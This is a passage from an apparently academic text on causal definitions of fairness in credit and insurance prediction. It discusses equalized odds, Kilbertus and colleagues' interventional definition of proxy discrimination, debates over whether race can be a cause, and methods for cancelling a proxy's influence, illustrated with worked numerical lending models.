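The noise is always normal with variance 1. It takes two steps to check that the stories generate the same data.

The first is to compare the distribution of W within each racial group. In the record story, W is A plus Y plus noise. Since Y is 1 with probability σ(2A) and −1 otherwise, W is centred on A + 1 with probability σ(2A) and on A − 1 otherwise. For people with A = 1, W is centred on 2 for 88% and on 0 for 12%. The income story gives W the same distribution for each value of A.

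The remaining step is to compare the chance of repayment given A and W. In the income story it is σ(2W) by construction. In the record story it has to be inferred from race and the record. Race alone makes the odds of repayment e^(2A) to one, and observing the record multiplies them by e^(2F). The odds are therefore e^(2(A + F)), or e^(2W), which corresponds to a probability of σ(2W). Since F = W − A and R = W hold numerically in both stories, the joint distribution of all the columns is the same in both.

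Suppose the analyst accepts W as a resolving variable. In the income story, race affects the score only through W, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the record story, one path runs directly from race to the score and another runs through repayment and the financial record. Neither passes through W, so the score exhibits unresolved discrimination. A statistical test can't distinguish the two scores because the data are the same in both stories.

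The score that satisfies equalized odds is F in both stories. If the analyst treats repayment (Y) as the resolving variable, F passes in the record story, where race affects the record only through repayment. F fails in the income story, where it is income with race subtracted. Hardt and colleagues call that subtraction a form of "corrective discrimination".

The construction is somewhat artificial. In the record story, W is just race plus financial record, and few analysts would accept that as a resolving variable. If they did, a lender could replace A + F with the column W, and the unresolved discrimination would disappear from the graph even though every applicant's score stayed the same. Hardt and colleagues' original point, that an income score and a score that adjusts for race can look identical in the data, still holds because it needs no resolving variables.

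The theorem also shows only that data cannot settle the matter *in general*. The two graphs imply different patterns of independence, and they produce the same data only because some relationships are exact, such as F = W − A. Researchers who infer graphs from data usually assume that such coincidences do not occur, an assumption called "faithfulness". Kilbertus and colleagues reply that they arise naturally here, since people who design predictors often make influences cancel on purpose.

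Data can still count against particular causal claims if we assume part of the causal graph. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) developed statistical tests that do this for the admissions case in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. These tests are consistent with the theorem because they use causal assumptions as well as the joint distribution.

### A price without proxy discrimination that fails the group tests

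A predictor can also fail group criteria when it makes no use of the protected attribute, even by inference. In the insurance example of Lindholm and colleagues, the best price is the rating factor X₁ whether or not the insurer knows the protected characteristic. The second factor, X₂, reveals much about the characteristic but nothing about the expected claim. Lindholm and colleagues show that this best price fails demographic parity, equalized odds and *predictive parity*, which requires Y and A to be independent among people with the same prediction.

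Demographic parity fails because X₁ has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected characteristic. Equalized odds fails because, among customers with the same claim, the protected characteristic still provides information about X₁. The variance of the price is 0.604 for customers whose claim is zero, but 0.520 for those whose protected characteristic is also zero. Under equalized odds, the two variances would be equal.

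The price fails predictive parity because the spread of claims among customers with the same price depends on their protected characteristic. These customers have the same expected claim whatever their characteristic, but the characteristic reveals X₂, which determines how widely claims vary. For customers with a price of zero, the variance of claims is about 1.2 if the characteristic is 0 and 4.5 if it is 2. The price would satisfy a weaker criterion that compared only average claims, and Lindholm and colleagues suggest that weaker versions may be worth looking for. The problem wouldn't arise if the outcome were yes or no, because the average would then determine the whole distribution.

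Lindholm and colleagues also object that demographic parity depends on who an insurer's customers are. A second company whose customers show no correlation between X₁ and the protected characteristic could use X₁ freely, while the first, they say, could only charge everyone the same price.

That last claim is too strong, because the price 0.99X₁ − 0.11X₂ is also independent of the protected characteristic (the two correlations cancel) and captures 99% of the variation in expected claims that X₁ captures. Demographic parity therefore sacrifices much less accuracy than Lindholm and colleagues suggest, but this hardly makes it more attractive. The new price would introduce a dependence on a proxy by charging people according to X₂, which has no bearing on their expected claims, purely because X₂ reveals the protected characteristic.

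### What group criteria are good for

Hardt and colleagues say that satisfying equalized odds does not conclusively prove that a predictor is fair, and that a predictor that violates it may still be fair. They recommend using it to find and measure possible problems that someone should then investigate.

Group criteria are useful for audits because they require only the predictions, the outcomes and the protected attribute, not a causal graph or access to the model. An auditor of a proprietary credit score may have nothing else to work with. But the outcomes must be trustworthy. If the recorded Y is biased, a model that reproduces the bias can still satisfy equalized odds.

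Hardt and colleagues also see a benefit in the incentives created by "equal opportunity", a weaker form of equalized odds that requires a lender to approve creditworthy people at the same rate in every group. If a lender predicts poorly for a small group, creditworthy members of that group usually lose out because the lender turns them down. Equal opportunity shifts some of this loss to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better data.

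"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tests group fairness criteria on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, counting people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Suppose a lender makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With a single cutoff for everyone, it would earn 99.3% of the highest possible profit, but among people who would not have defaulted, Black people would be much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people. Equal opportunity would close that gap and leave the lender 92.8% of the highest possible profit, compared with 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

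A gap like that is a good reason to examine the score, but the approval rates alone do not show the cause of the gap. The score might predict default less accurately for some groups, or it might use features such as the number of bank accounts a person keeps, which may vary with culture. The gap might also reflect the effect of neighbourhoods on credit histories.

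## Defining the absence of proxy discrimination by intervention

To find out whether neighbourhoods affect a lender's predictions, one would ideally assign the same people to different neighbourhoods and see whether the predictions change. Kilbertus and colleagues base their main definition on this thought experiment. A predictor R exhibits *no proxy discrimination* based on a proxy P if

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

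In other words, the predictions must have the same distribution whichever neighbourhood score someone assigns to every applicant.

Kilbertus and colleagues also give a criterion that one can check on the graph. A variable that is not itself a proxy exhibits *potential proxy discrimination* if a proxy blocks a directed path from the protected attribute A to that variable. Credit history (X) meets this criterion because of the path A → P → X. Any predictor that takes credit history or neighbourhood as an input also meets it.

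### Paths and net effects

A path shows only that influence is possible. A model may receive the neighbourhood as an input and ignore it, and Tschantz points out that the graph would look the same if the model gave everyone the same prediction. Two influences may also cancel. Take the predictor R = X − 0.5P in the numerical model. Under the intervention do(P = p), credit history becomes X = A + 0.5p + N_X, so

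R = A + 0.5p + N_X − 0.5p = A + N_X

The neighbourhood score p cancels out. A better neighbourhood still improves people's credit histories, but the term −0.5P exactly offsets the effect of that improvement on the prediction. This predictor therefore exhibits potential proxy discrimination, because two paths run through P, but not proxy discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues aim for this kind of cancellation, and the same algebra gives a procedure for choosing the weights.

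The implication does hold in the other direction. If no path through the neighbourhood reaches the prediction, intervening on the neighbourhood cannot change the prediction.

The definition allows a predictor to be correlated with the proxy. The predictor R = X − 0.5P = A + N_X has no proxy effect, but its correlation with neighbourhood is 0.5 because race affects both. A routine correlation check would therefore flag R but not the regressed-out predictor 2(X − P), which is uncorrelated with neighbourhood but has a proxy effect of −1.

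The lender also loses some information, because a predictor that satisfies the definition has to ignore the real improvement in repayment that a better neighbourhood brings, as well as any mistaken inference about race.

Requiring a zero proxy effect reflects the benevolent viewpoint, which objects only to paths through a proxy. The skeptical viewpoint, which accepts only paths through a resolving variable, can reach different verdicts. If the lender's model uses both credit history and neighbourhood, three paths lead from race to the prediction:

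| Path | Benevolent (neighbourhood is a proxy) | Skeptical (credit history is resolving) | Skeptical (nothing is resolving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → P → R | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| A → P → X → R | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| A → X → R | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

A proxy differs from a variable that is merely not resolving because the benevolent and skeptical viewpoints treat unlabelled variables differently. If the analyst labels neighbourhood a proxy and leaves credit history unlabelled, the benevolent viewpoint lets race act directly through credit history, while the skeptical viewpoint does not. Kilbertus and colleagues think it may be too restrictive to allow only a few designated features when race affects so much. However, the benevolent viewpoint also lets race act through any proxy the analyst forgot to label.

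### Direct influence and total effect

An auditor who can run a model can change one input, leave the others alone and see whether the output changes. Tschantz calls this *influence*, a notion that goes back to work by Datta and colleagues. The definition of Kilbertus and colleagues uses the *total effect* instead, which lets the other inputs respond to the change. Tschantz gives two tiny models, each with a proxy P and one other feature X₁, in which only one of the two exists:

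- **Influence without a total effect.** The model's output is P + X₁, and in the population P sets X₁ to −P. Raising P from 0 to 1 while holding X₁ at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. But a person whose P is 1 has an X₁ of −1, so everyone's output is 0.
- **A total effect without influence.** The model's output is X₁, and in the population P sets X₁ to P. With X₁ held fixed, changing P does nothing. When X₁ responds, the output changes by as much as P does.

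For a linear predictor, the total effect is the direct influence plus the influence through credit history. The table shows how the prediction in the numerical model changes when P rises by one.

| Predictor | Direct influence | Through credit history | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2X + 0.5P (race deleted) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2.29X (race and neighbourhood deleted) | 0 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 2(X − P) (neighbourhood regressed out) | −2 | 1 | −1 |
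| X − 0.5P | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An auditor who looked only at direct influence would clear the second predictor and object to the last.

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) describe a more realistic case in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*. An employer scores applicants for a software job on their degree subject and years of programming experience, and degree subject may act as a proxy for gender. The model gives experience a large weight and degree subject almost none. But people who study software engineering program throughout their degrees, while others are more likely to start after graduating. If the degree adds three years of experience and each year is worth two points, the degree adds six points through experience, although its own weight is close to zero. Under the definition of Kilbertus and colleagues, the model could count as discriminating on degree subject.

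Many people would find that verdict too harsh, since programming experience is relevant to a programming job. An analyst who agrees can call experience a resolving variable or decline to label degree subject a proxy. The total effect doesn't distinguish between skills learned in a degree and damage to a credit file caused by where someone lives.

Résumé experiments such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's measure direct influence, because they change only the name on the résumé. If the same applicants had gone by different names throughout their working lives, their work histories would probably have differed too, and the total effect would include that difference.

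The two measures also require different knowledge. Finding the direct influence only requires running the model or reading its weights. Finding the total effect also requires knowing how much neighbourhoods change credit histories, and Kilbertus and colleagues stress that this cannot in general be determined from data without a causal graph.

### Weaker and individual versions

Kilbertus and colleagues add two variants of their definition. A predictor exhibits *no proxy discrimination in expectation* if only the average prediction stays the same:

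E[R | do(P = p)] = E[R | do(P = p′)] for all p and p′

This version is weaker because it allows predictions to have the same average but very different spreads across neighbourhoods. An unusual but valid predictor in the numerical model is R = P × (X − 0.5P). Under do(P = p), it equals p × (A + N_X), which averages zero in every neighbourhood. If the lender approves everyone with a prediction above 2, it approves nobody in a neighbourhood with score 0 and about 32% of people in a neighbourhood with score 3.

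Kilbertus and colleagues prove that any predictor of the form λ(X − E[X | do(P)]) + c, where λ and c are constants, satisfies the weaker version. Their guarantee for the full definition requires the neighbourhood's effect on credit history to be linear and additive. If bad neighbourhoods also make credit histories vary more, subtracting the average doesn't remove the extra variation.

The other variant compares people with identical features. A predictor exhibits *no individual proxy discrimination* if

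Pr(R | do(P = p), X = x) = Pr(R | do(P = p′), X = x) for all x, p and p′

This refinement reverses the conclusion about cancellation. The prediction is a formula r(P, X), so fixing both P and X determines its value. The condition becomes r(p, x) = r(p′, x), which forbids direct influence by requiring that people with the same credit history receive the same prediction whatever their neighbourhood.

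For a linear predictor aX + bP, the individual version therefore requires b = 0. The main definition requires the total effect, 0.5a + b, to be zero, so b must be −0.5a. Both conditions hold only if a and b are both zero, in which case everyone gets the same prediction. The individual version rules out the term that cancels the neighbourhood's effect. Deleting the neighbourhood column satisfies the individual version but leaves a total effect of 1.14.

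The NeurIPS reviewer thought the individual version came closer to ordinary ideas of fairness. In the reviewer's example, a person's name affects their past employment, which affects the prediction. A predictor might show no overall effect of the name and still discriminate by name among people with a particular employment history.

The predictor X − 0.5P can give different predictions to applicants with the same credit history because they live in different neighbourhoods. If two applicants both have a credit history of 1, and their neighbourhood scores are 2 and −2, their predictions are 0 and 2 respectively. The applicant from the better neighbourhood could fairly complain that the lender lowered their prediction because of their address.

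The applicant from the worse neighbourhood can answer that neighbourhood added one point to the first applicant's credit history and took one away from the second's, so everything else about the second applicant, A + N_X, is two points better. A lender that treats the two alike because their records match passes on the harm that the neighbourhood did. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that the individual version may compare people who differ in ways nobody recorded. Which complaint deserves more weight is a moral question, and no predictor that makes any use of these two inputs can satisfy both applicants' principles.

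None of the three versions compares the decisions that the same person would receive in different neighbourhoods. In an example adapted from Tschantz, a lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant. It approves applicants who get heads in one neighbourhood and those who get tails in another. In each neighbourhood, half of the applicants with any given credit history get a loan, so the lender passes all three tests. Yet whichever way an applicant's coin landed, moving them to the other neighbourhood would reverse the decision. Ruling this out requires a counterfactual comparison, which holds a person's own circumstances and luck fixed.

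### Whether race and sex can be causes

Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination without intervening on race or sex, so they avoid part of an old dispute about whether such attributes can be causes. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland popularised the slogan "no causation without manipulation". On this view, it makes no sense to call race a cause, because no experimenter could assign it. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Judea Pearl complains that the slogan has become dogma and made it taboo to call sex or race a cause. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) cites one of Pearl's examples, the effect of the moon's gravity on the tides. Nobody can move the moon, but a model can still represent what would happen if its pull were different.

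In 2014, the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson suggested a middle position. Researchers who estimate an "effect of race" can often interpret it as the answer to a different question, such as how much of a racial gap would remain if Black and White children grew up in equally well-off families and neighbourhoods. The hypothetical change is to the children's circumstances, not their race.

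In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a deeper objection, about what race and sex are. They focus on *modularity*, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism, which can be changed while the rest stay as they were. In the Berkeley admissions graph, modularity implies that one could break the link between sex and department choice without changing what sex is or how it affects admissions.

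Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is a mistake, and explain why with an analogy to religion. If a causal diagram has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible, modularity implies that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects. But Mass and the papacy are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. They are *constitutive* of it, as hydrogen and oxygen are of water, so they are not its effects.

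Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the same goes for sex. In our society, mathematics is "a male-y thing", and patterns like this are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. To show that these patterns matter morally, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps cruel, but it would not be the kind of discrimination that worries us in the case of sex, because earlobes have no social meaning. Removing everything the graph lists as an effect of sex leaves a bodily trait like an earlobe, and the "direct effect" of that trait would no longer capture what is wrong with sex discrimination.

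They grant that one can vary such features for an individual, for example by telling an employer that a Catholic candidate rejects papal infallibility, but they object that this doesn't separate the two things at the level of society. They also doubt the value of asking about worlds in which Black and White families have equally prosperous neighbourhoods, since the answers may not show whether a practice is discriminatory in this world. They propose replacing causal graphs with diagrams of what constitutes a social category.

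Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by elimination. Suppose a bank denies a mortgage to a woman named Nora, and someone asks whether she would have got it had she not been Latina. If races do not exist, the question is not about anything. If race is a social construction that we keep as a concept in order to fight injustice, Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can vary it separately from that purpose. The remaining option is that race is a biological trait, a view they regard as scientifically outdated.

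The middle step of this argument seems too quick, because something socially constructed can still have effects, as money does. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of this reply using *causal abstraction*, a way of relating a coarse causal model to a detailed one. Its example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Redness is a cause of the pecking even though nobody can make an object red without making it some particular shade.

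On this account, race is a coarse description of many finer attributes and social relations. Changing race therefore means changing some of them, which Mossé and colleagues regard as an expected feature of abstraction. An analyst still has to specify which finer attributes make up race. The method makes disagreements about this precise but doesn't resolve them, and analysts who specify race differently can reach different verdicts about whether discrimination occurred.

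Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, challenges the premise, shared by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann and many experimenters, that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. Leavitt considers a prosecutor who reads the file of a Black or a White person arrested in New York. An experimenter can compare files that both list Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood, as the place of arrest, or let the place vary as it does in society, so that the White person's file is more likely to list the Upper East Side. Race remains well defined when the neighbourhood changes because descent determines who counts as Black or White. Both comparisons measure causal effects on the prosecutor's decision, and randomising the files can recover either effect.

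The result can depend on whether other traits are held equal or vary with the protected attribute. Leavitt reanalysed a campaign experiment to see whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. With candidates' other traits held equal, the effect of ethnicity was indistinguishable from zero. When the traits associated with ethnicity varied along with it, Hispanic voters clearly preferred Hispanic candidates.

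### Intervening on names and neighbourhoods instead

Kilbertus and colleagues respond to these difficulties by intervening on more tangible attributes, such as a person's name or address. People do change these, so it is at least clear what such an intervention would involve. Another NeurIPS reviewer welcomed this approach, calling the idea of changing a person's race unwieldy or even absurd.

But removing the effect of a proxy can leave most of the effect of race. The reviewer who preferred the individual version pointed out that gender affects employment through opportunities and social attitudes as well as names. In the numerical model, X − 0.5P has no proxy effect, but it still rises by one point for each point of A, and race accounts for half of its variance. This is acceptable from the benevolent viewpoint, but it may not be to someone whose original concern was race.

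Intervening on proxies instead of race doesn't avoid causal claims about race either. The equation Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) doesn't contain A, and P could be any variable, such as shoe size. Race matters only because Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a descendant of A, which requires an arrow from race to neighbourhood. If living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what it means to be Black in the United States, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument counts against that arrow too. One could drop the arrow and define proxies by their correlation with race, and the equation would still make sense.

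Kasirzadeh and Smart extend their criticism to Kilbertus and colleagues in a footnote. The criticism applies most clearly to the work on unresolved discrimination, where one procedure requires predictions to stay the same under interventions on A. Kasirzadeh and Smart also reject the suggestion that researchers could intervene on the *perception* of race, because people disagree about what they are perceiving.

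Leavitt notes a related problem with names, which is that a name that changes the race an employer perceives may also change what the employer assumes about other traits. Some researchers look for names that signal only race. Leavitt reports that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider the additional assumptions part of what makes a name a racial signal, so using a name that doesn't prompt them would miss some of the discrimination.

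Neighbourhoods are easier to reason about, but "setting the neighbourhood" can mean several things. Editing the address on an application doesn't change the credit history, so it shows only the neighbourhood's direct influence. Moving an adult applicant would probably change the credit history a little, judging by Bakker and colleagues' study of US credit records, and growing up somewhere else would change it much more. The coefficient of 0.5 in the numerical model would differ in each case, and so would the amount of P the lender has to subtract.

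## Cancelling the proxy's influence step by step

Kilbertus and colleagues describe a four-step procedure for finding predictors like X − 0.5P, in which the weight on neighbourhood (P) cancels the neighbourhood's effect on credit history (X). The lender uses the structural equations to work out which weights cancel the neighbourhood's influence, then picks the most accurate predictor with such weights.

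### The four steps

The lender begins by choosing a form for its predictor. A linear one is R = λ_P·P + λ_X·X, with both weights left open. In the linear template, P = α_P·A + N_P and X = α_X·A + βP + N_X. The steps are then:

1. Intervene on the proxy, so that P = p replaces P's own equation.
2. Substitute the structural equations into R until only roots remain, which are variables without parents in the new graph. Here the roots are A, N_X and the assigned value p, and the result is R = (λ_P + λ_X·β)p + λ_X(α_X·A + N_X).
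3. Require R to have the same distribution for every p. Since p appears only in the first term, its coefficient has to be zero, so λ_P = −λ_X·β.
4. Fit the remaining weights to labelled data, meaning past applicants whose repayment the lender knows.

Putting the constraint from step 3 back into the predictor gives

R = λ(X − βP)

with a single number, λ, left to fit. The bracket is the applicant's credit history minus the part that the neighbourhood contributed. With several features, the weight on P has to offset the neighbourhood's combined effect through all of them, which is still only one constraint.

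This correction requires P as a model input. If the lender may not use neighbourhood, λ_P is zero, and the constraint forces λ_X to zero as well, so everyone gets the same prediction. (A lender with several features could look for weights whose neighbourhood effects offset one another, but that limits how it can use those features.) The rule that keeps addresses out of US credit scores therefore also prevents the credit bureaus from making this correction. Even a current address would not be enough if the neighbourhood that matters is the one where an applicant grew up, as Bakker and colleagues' results suggest.

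### The corrected predictor in the numerical model

To apply the formula, the lender needs to know β, which is 0.5 in the numerical model. Regressing X on P alone overstates β, but regressing X on both A and P gives weights of 1 and 0.5, which match the structural equation, so the weight on P is β. The lender needs applicants' race to run this regression, but the predictor itself uses only X and P, so the lender doesn't have to ask new applicants for their race.

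A lender without any record of race could try an instrumental variable, a standard tool for estimating effects despite a hidden confounder. The instrument would have to change where people live, have no connection with race and affect credit history only through neighbourhood. A housing lottery might qualify. Whichever method the lender uses, any error in β leaves some of the proxy effect in place or overcorrects for it.

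To find λ, the lender regresses repayment on X − 0.5P, which equals A + N_X. Both parts have variance 1, so someone who scores one point higher has, on average, half a point more of each. A point of A raises repayment by 4.5 in total: 3 directly, 1 through credit history, and 0.5 through neighbourhood and then credit history. A point of N_X raises it by 1. So λ = 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.75, and the fitted predictor is

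R = 2.75(X − 0.5P)

Its proxy effect is 0 and its mean squared error is 7.375. The fitting has to come last, because if the lender changed only the weight on P in the earlier predictor 2X + 0.5P, setting it to −1, the proxy effect would also be 0 but the error would be 8.5.

| Predictor | Proxy effect | Total effect of one point of A | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + 3A (race used) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
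| 2X + 0.5P (race deleted) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2.29X (race and neighbourhood deleted) | 1.14 | 3.43 | 4.21 |
| 2.75(X − 0.5P) | 0 | 2.75 | 7.375 |
| X − 0.5P + 3.5A (race used) | 0 | 4.5 | 1.25 |

The last row shows where the lost accuracy goes. A lender that could use race directly would cancel the neighbourhood's influence and still have an error of only 1.25, just 0.25 above the minimum. That 0.25 is the cost of ignoring the neighbourhood's real effect on repayment. The remaining 6.125 comes from not knowing applicants' race. Cancellation is expensive here mainly because the lender can no longer use neighbourhood as a clue to race. (Going by what Coots and colleagues say about US fair lending law, an American lender could not use the predictor in the last row.)

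The corrected predictor still rises by 2.75 for each point of A, compared with 3.5 when the lender merely deleted race. The procedure leaves this influence in place because it runs along A → X, which the benevolent viewpoint allows. In 2X + 0.5P, race contributes 1.5 points through neighbourhood and 2 directly through credit history. Cancellation removes the 1.5, but refitting raises the 2 to 2.75 because the corrected credit history is now the only clue to race. For someone concerned about race rather than neighbourhood, the correction achieves less than the zero in the table suggests.

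### Theorem 2 and its assumptions

Kilbertus and colleagues' Theorem 2 extends the result beyond linear predictors. It assumes that the proxy's influence on the features is additive and linear:

X = g(other roots) + μP

Here μ is a constant, and g can be any function of race, noise and whatever else has no parents. The theorem states that any predictor of the form

R = r(X − E[X | do(P)])

exhibits no proxy discrimination, for any function r. The proof is short. Under an intervention, the average of X is a constant plus μP, so subtracting it removes μP and leaves g shifted by a constant. Since changing P doesn't change g, it can't change the prediction either. The function r could be an approval threshold, a decision tree or a large neural network.

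Kilbertus and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Suppose that R is a smooth, strictly increasing or decreasing function of some score, and that the proxy's influence on this score is additive and linear too. Then the lender can avoid proxy discrimination only by using a predictor of the form in the theorem.

The assumption rules out a neighbourhood effect that differs by race, but there are hints of one in the county data from Bakker and colleagues' study. Suppose two racial groups are equally large, and a point of P adds 0.8 to credit history in one and 0.2 in the other. The average is 0.5, so the lender subtracts 0.5P. If everyone then moves to a neighbourhood one point better, corrected credit histories rise by 0.3 in the first group and fall by 0.3 in the second. A linear model's average prediction stays the same, but the first group gains and the second loses. To subtract the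 right amount for each applicant, the lender would need to know their race.

### Effects that subtraction cannot remove

The four-step procedure can also handle non-linear equations that are what Kilbertus and colleagues call *expressible*. After the substitution in step 2, the lender must be able to rewrite R as a function of two arguments, P and a quantity that doesn't involve P, without leaving its chosen class of predictors. The class must also contain a predictor that ignores the first argument.

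For example, suppose P has a multiplicative effect on X, so that X = P × M. Here M represents the applicant's own financial habits and is equally likely to be 1 or 3, regardless of the neighbourhood they are assigned. If we intervene to set P, the average of X is 2P.

| | Neighbourhood with P = 1 | Neighbourhood with P = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history, X | 1 or 3 | 2 or 6 |
| After subtraction, X − 2P | −1 or 1 | −2 or 2 |
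| After division, X / P | 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 |

Subtraction gives both neighbourhoods an average of zero but leaves the scores twice as spread out in the second. A lender that approves everyone above 1.5 would approve nobody in the first neighbourhood and half the applicants in the second. This predictor satisfies the weaker definition, no proxy discrimination in expectation, but not the main one. Division removes the effect entirely. Kilbertus gives this as the general remedy when P enters only as a multiplying factor that is never zero. (Taking logarithms also works, because log X = log P + log M is additive.)

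A lender that considers only linear predictors could not find X / P, so the constraint would force it to ignore credit history. Whether a problem is expressible therefore depends on which predictors the lender will consider as well as on how neighbourhoods affect people. Some forms may have no remedy. In Kilbertus's example, P appears in the predictor as sin(e^(X₁·P)), where X₁ is another feature, and it is unclear how having P as a separate input would help to neutralise that.

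A reviewer of the paper by Kilbertus and colleagues warned that the correction depends critically on the assumed functional form, and the published version acknowledges this. The limitation is serious because nobody knows the exact equation that links a childhood neighbourhood to a credit file. A lender that subtracts when it should divide will see equal averages and may not check any further.

### Keeping only the influence through a resolving variable

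A similar procedure exists for the skeptical viewpoint. A second lender with the same data and graph might consider neighbourhood a fair basis for lending but object to race's direct effect on credit history. Neighbourhood, P, would then be a resolving variable.

This lender also intervenes on P, but it replaces P with a random draw, η, that has the same distribution as P in the population. Doing so cuts the arrow from race to neighbourhood and keeps the ordinary variation between neighbourhoods. After substitution, the predictor is

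R = (λ_P + 0.5λ_X)η + λ_X(A + N_X)

The lender now requires R to have the same distribution whatever value someone assigns to A. But A enters through the term λ_X·A, and the predictor has no other term to offset it. The obvious solution is to set λ_X = 0, which discards credit history altogether, including the part that comes from neighbourhood and that this lender regards as fair. The best remaining predictor is 2.5P, with an error of 10.

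If the lender adds race as an input with weight λ_A, it can set λ_A = −λ_X and cancel race's direct effect on credit history. The best predictor is then X − A + 2P, with an error of 9. This lender has to know every applicant's race to remove race's influence, whereas the first lender needed race only in its training data. Kilbertus and colleagues call this a "subtle asymmetry", but it means that a lender that is not allowed to use race cannot use this method.

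Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, built a version that does not assume linear effects and released it as the software package fairadapt. In their example, gender affects education, and both affect salary. If a woman's education is at the 60th percentile among women, the program replaces it with the education level at the 60th percentile among men. It then finds her salary percentile among women with her original education and gives her the salary at that percentile among men with her new education level. It works through the variables in causal order and leaves resolving variables unchanged. Because it matches whole distributions using random forests (averages of many decision trees), it can correct differences in spread that subtraction would miss. It assumes that the protected attribute has no causes in the graph and that there are no hidden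 confounders. For linear additive models, Plečko and Meinshausen prove that the requirement reduces to one linear constraint, of which λ_A = −λ_X is an instance.

*Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (2020) presents a similar method for ranking, which recalculates candidates' scores as if they all belonged to one reference group defined by race and gender. A variable between the sensitive attributes and the score keeps its original value if it is resolving. Otherwise, the method replaces it with the value predicted for the reference group plus the candidate's own residual. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) gives the example of a weight-lifting score, which stays unchanged if the analyst accepts it as resolving.

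### Adjusting the training data as well

Plečko and Meinshausen noticed that correcting the features is not always enough. In one of their examples, the protected attribute affects a feature, which in turn affects the outcome. The attribute also affects a resolving variable that has no effect on the outcome. After the program removes the attribute's effect from the feature, that effect remains in the recorded outcomes. A regression then gives weight to the resolving variable, which is useful only because it carries information about the attribute, and predicts higher outcomes for the same group as before. The predictor still satisfies the fairness condition because the influence runs through a resolving variable. To fix this, they adjust the outcomes in the training data along with the features.

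The corrected predictor in the numerical model has a mild form of this problem. Its weight of 2.75 is the sum of 1 from the effect of credit history itself on repayment, 1.5 from inferring race, and 0.25 from inferring neighbourhood. Applicants with a high corrected credit history tend to live in better neighbourhoods, so the model predicts higher repayment for them. If the lender also subtracts 0.5P from past repayment scores before fitting, the predictor becomes 2.5(X − 0.5P), and its error against actual repayment rises from 7.375 to 7.5.

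A lender could instead generate new training data without the unwanted effect. *DECAF* (2021) presents a system that trains a separate generator for each variable in a causal graph and runs them in sequence to produce synthetic records. The user can remove an arrow without retraining by feeding the affected variable's generator a substitute for the true cause, such as a random draw or one fixed value for everyone. Hospitals, lending regulators and statistical agencies increasingly publish synthetic tables to protect privacy, according to *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026), so they could in principle remove an influence before anyone trains a model on the data.

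To cancel the proxy's influence, the lender would have to cut the arrow from neighbourhood to credit history in the synthetic data and also subtract 0.5P from each real applicant's credit history. If the generator of credit histories always receives P = 0, the best predictor from synthetic credit history alone is 2.5X. Real applicants' credit histories still contain the neighbourhood's effect, so without the subtraction this predictor has a proxy effect of 1.25 on them, which is worse than the 1.14 from simple deletion.

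### Tests with learned models

Kilbertus and colleagues' 2017 paper contains no experiments, which one reviewer listed as a weakness ("not even synthetic"). The published conclusion describes experimental validation as beyond the paper's scope. Later researchers have tested related methods that replace the algebra of step 3 with a penalty during training.

In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate how each variable depends on its direct causes and use the estimates to simulate people under different interventions. They then train a neural network to minimise its prediction error plus a penalty for differences between its predictions under those interventions. The penalty uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between two samples that reflects differences in spread and shape as well as in averages. They point out that the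 method applies directly to Kilbertus and colleagues' definition when the intervention is on the proxy.

With a penalty, the lender does not need to solve for the weights by hand, so it can try the method on equations too complicated for the four steps. But the penalty does not guarantee a zero effect. The remaining influence depends on the size of the penalty and on how well the simulation matches reality.

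Zuo and colleagues tested the method on random linear models with 5 to 30 variables. Networks that used every input, or every input except the sensitive one, had low error but high unfairness. A model restricted to variables that the sensitive attribute does not affect had almost no unfairness but predicted much worse. With some penalties, the method came close to the best result on both measures.

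Zuo and colleagues also used two real datasets. The first has records of 395 students, with sex as the sensitive attribute and mathematics grades as the outcome. The test set contained only 39 students, so they warn that the measured unfairness may be inaccurate. The second covers 32,581 borrowers, and the interventions set age to 23 or 30. Age affects every other feature in their graph, so a lender that discarded all affected features would have nothing left. On both datasets, a larger penalty reduced unfairness but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

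We can learn little about neighbourhoods from these results, though. In both graphs the sensitive attribute has no causes, so intervening on it is the same as conditioning on it, and the penalty just pushes the network towards demographic parity. Neighbourhood is harder because race confounds it.

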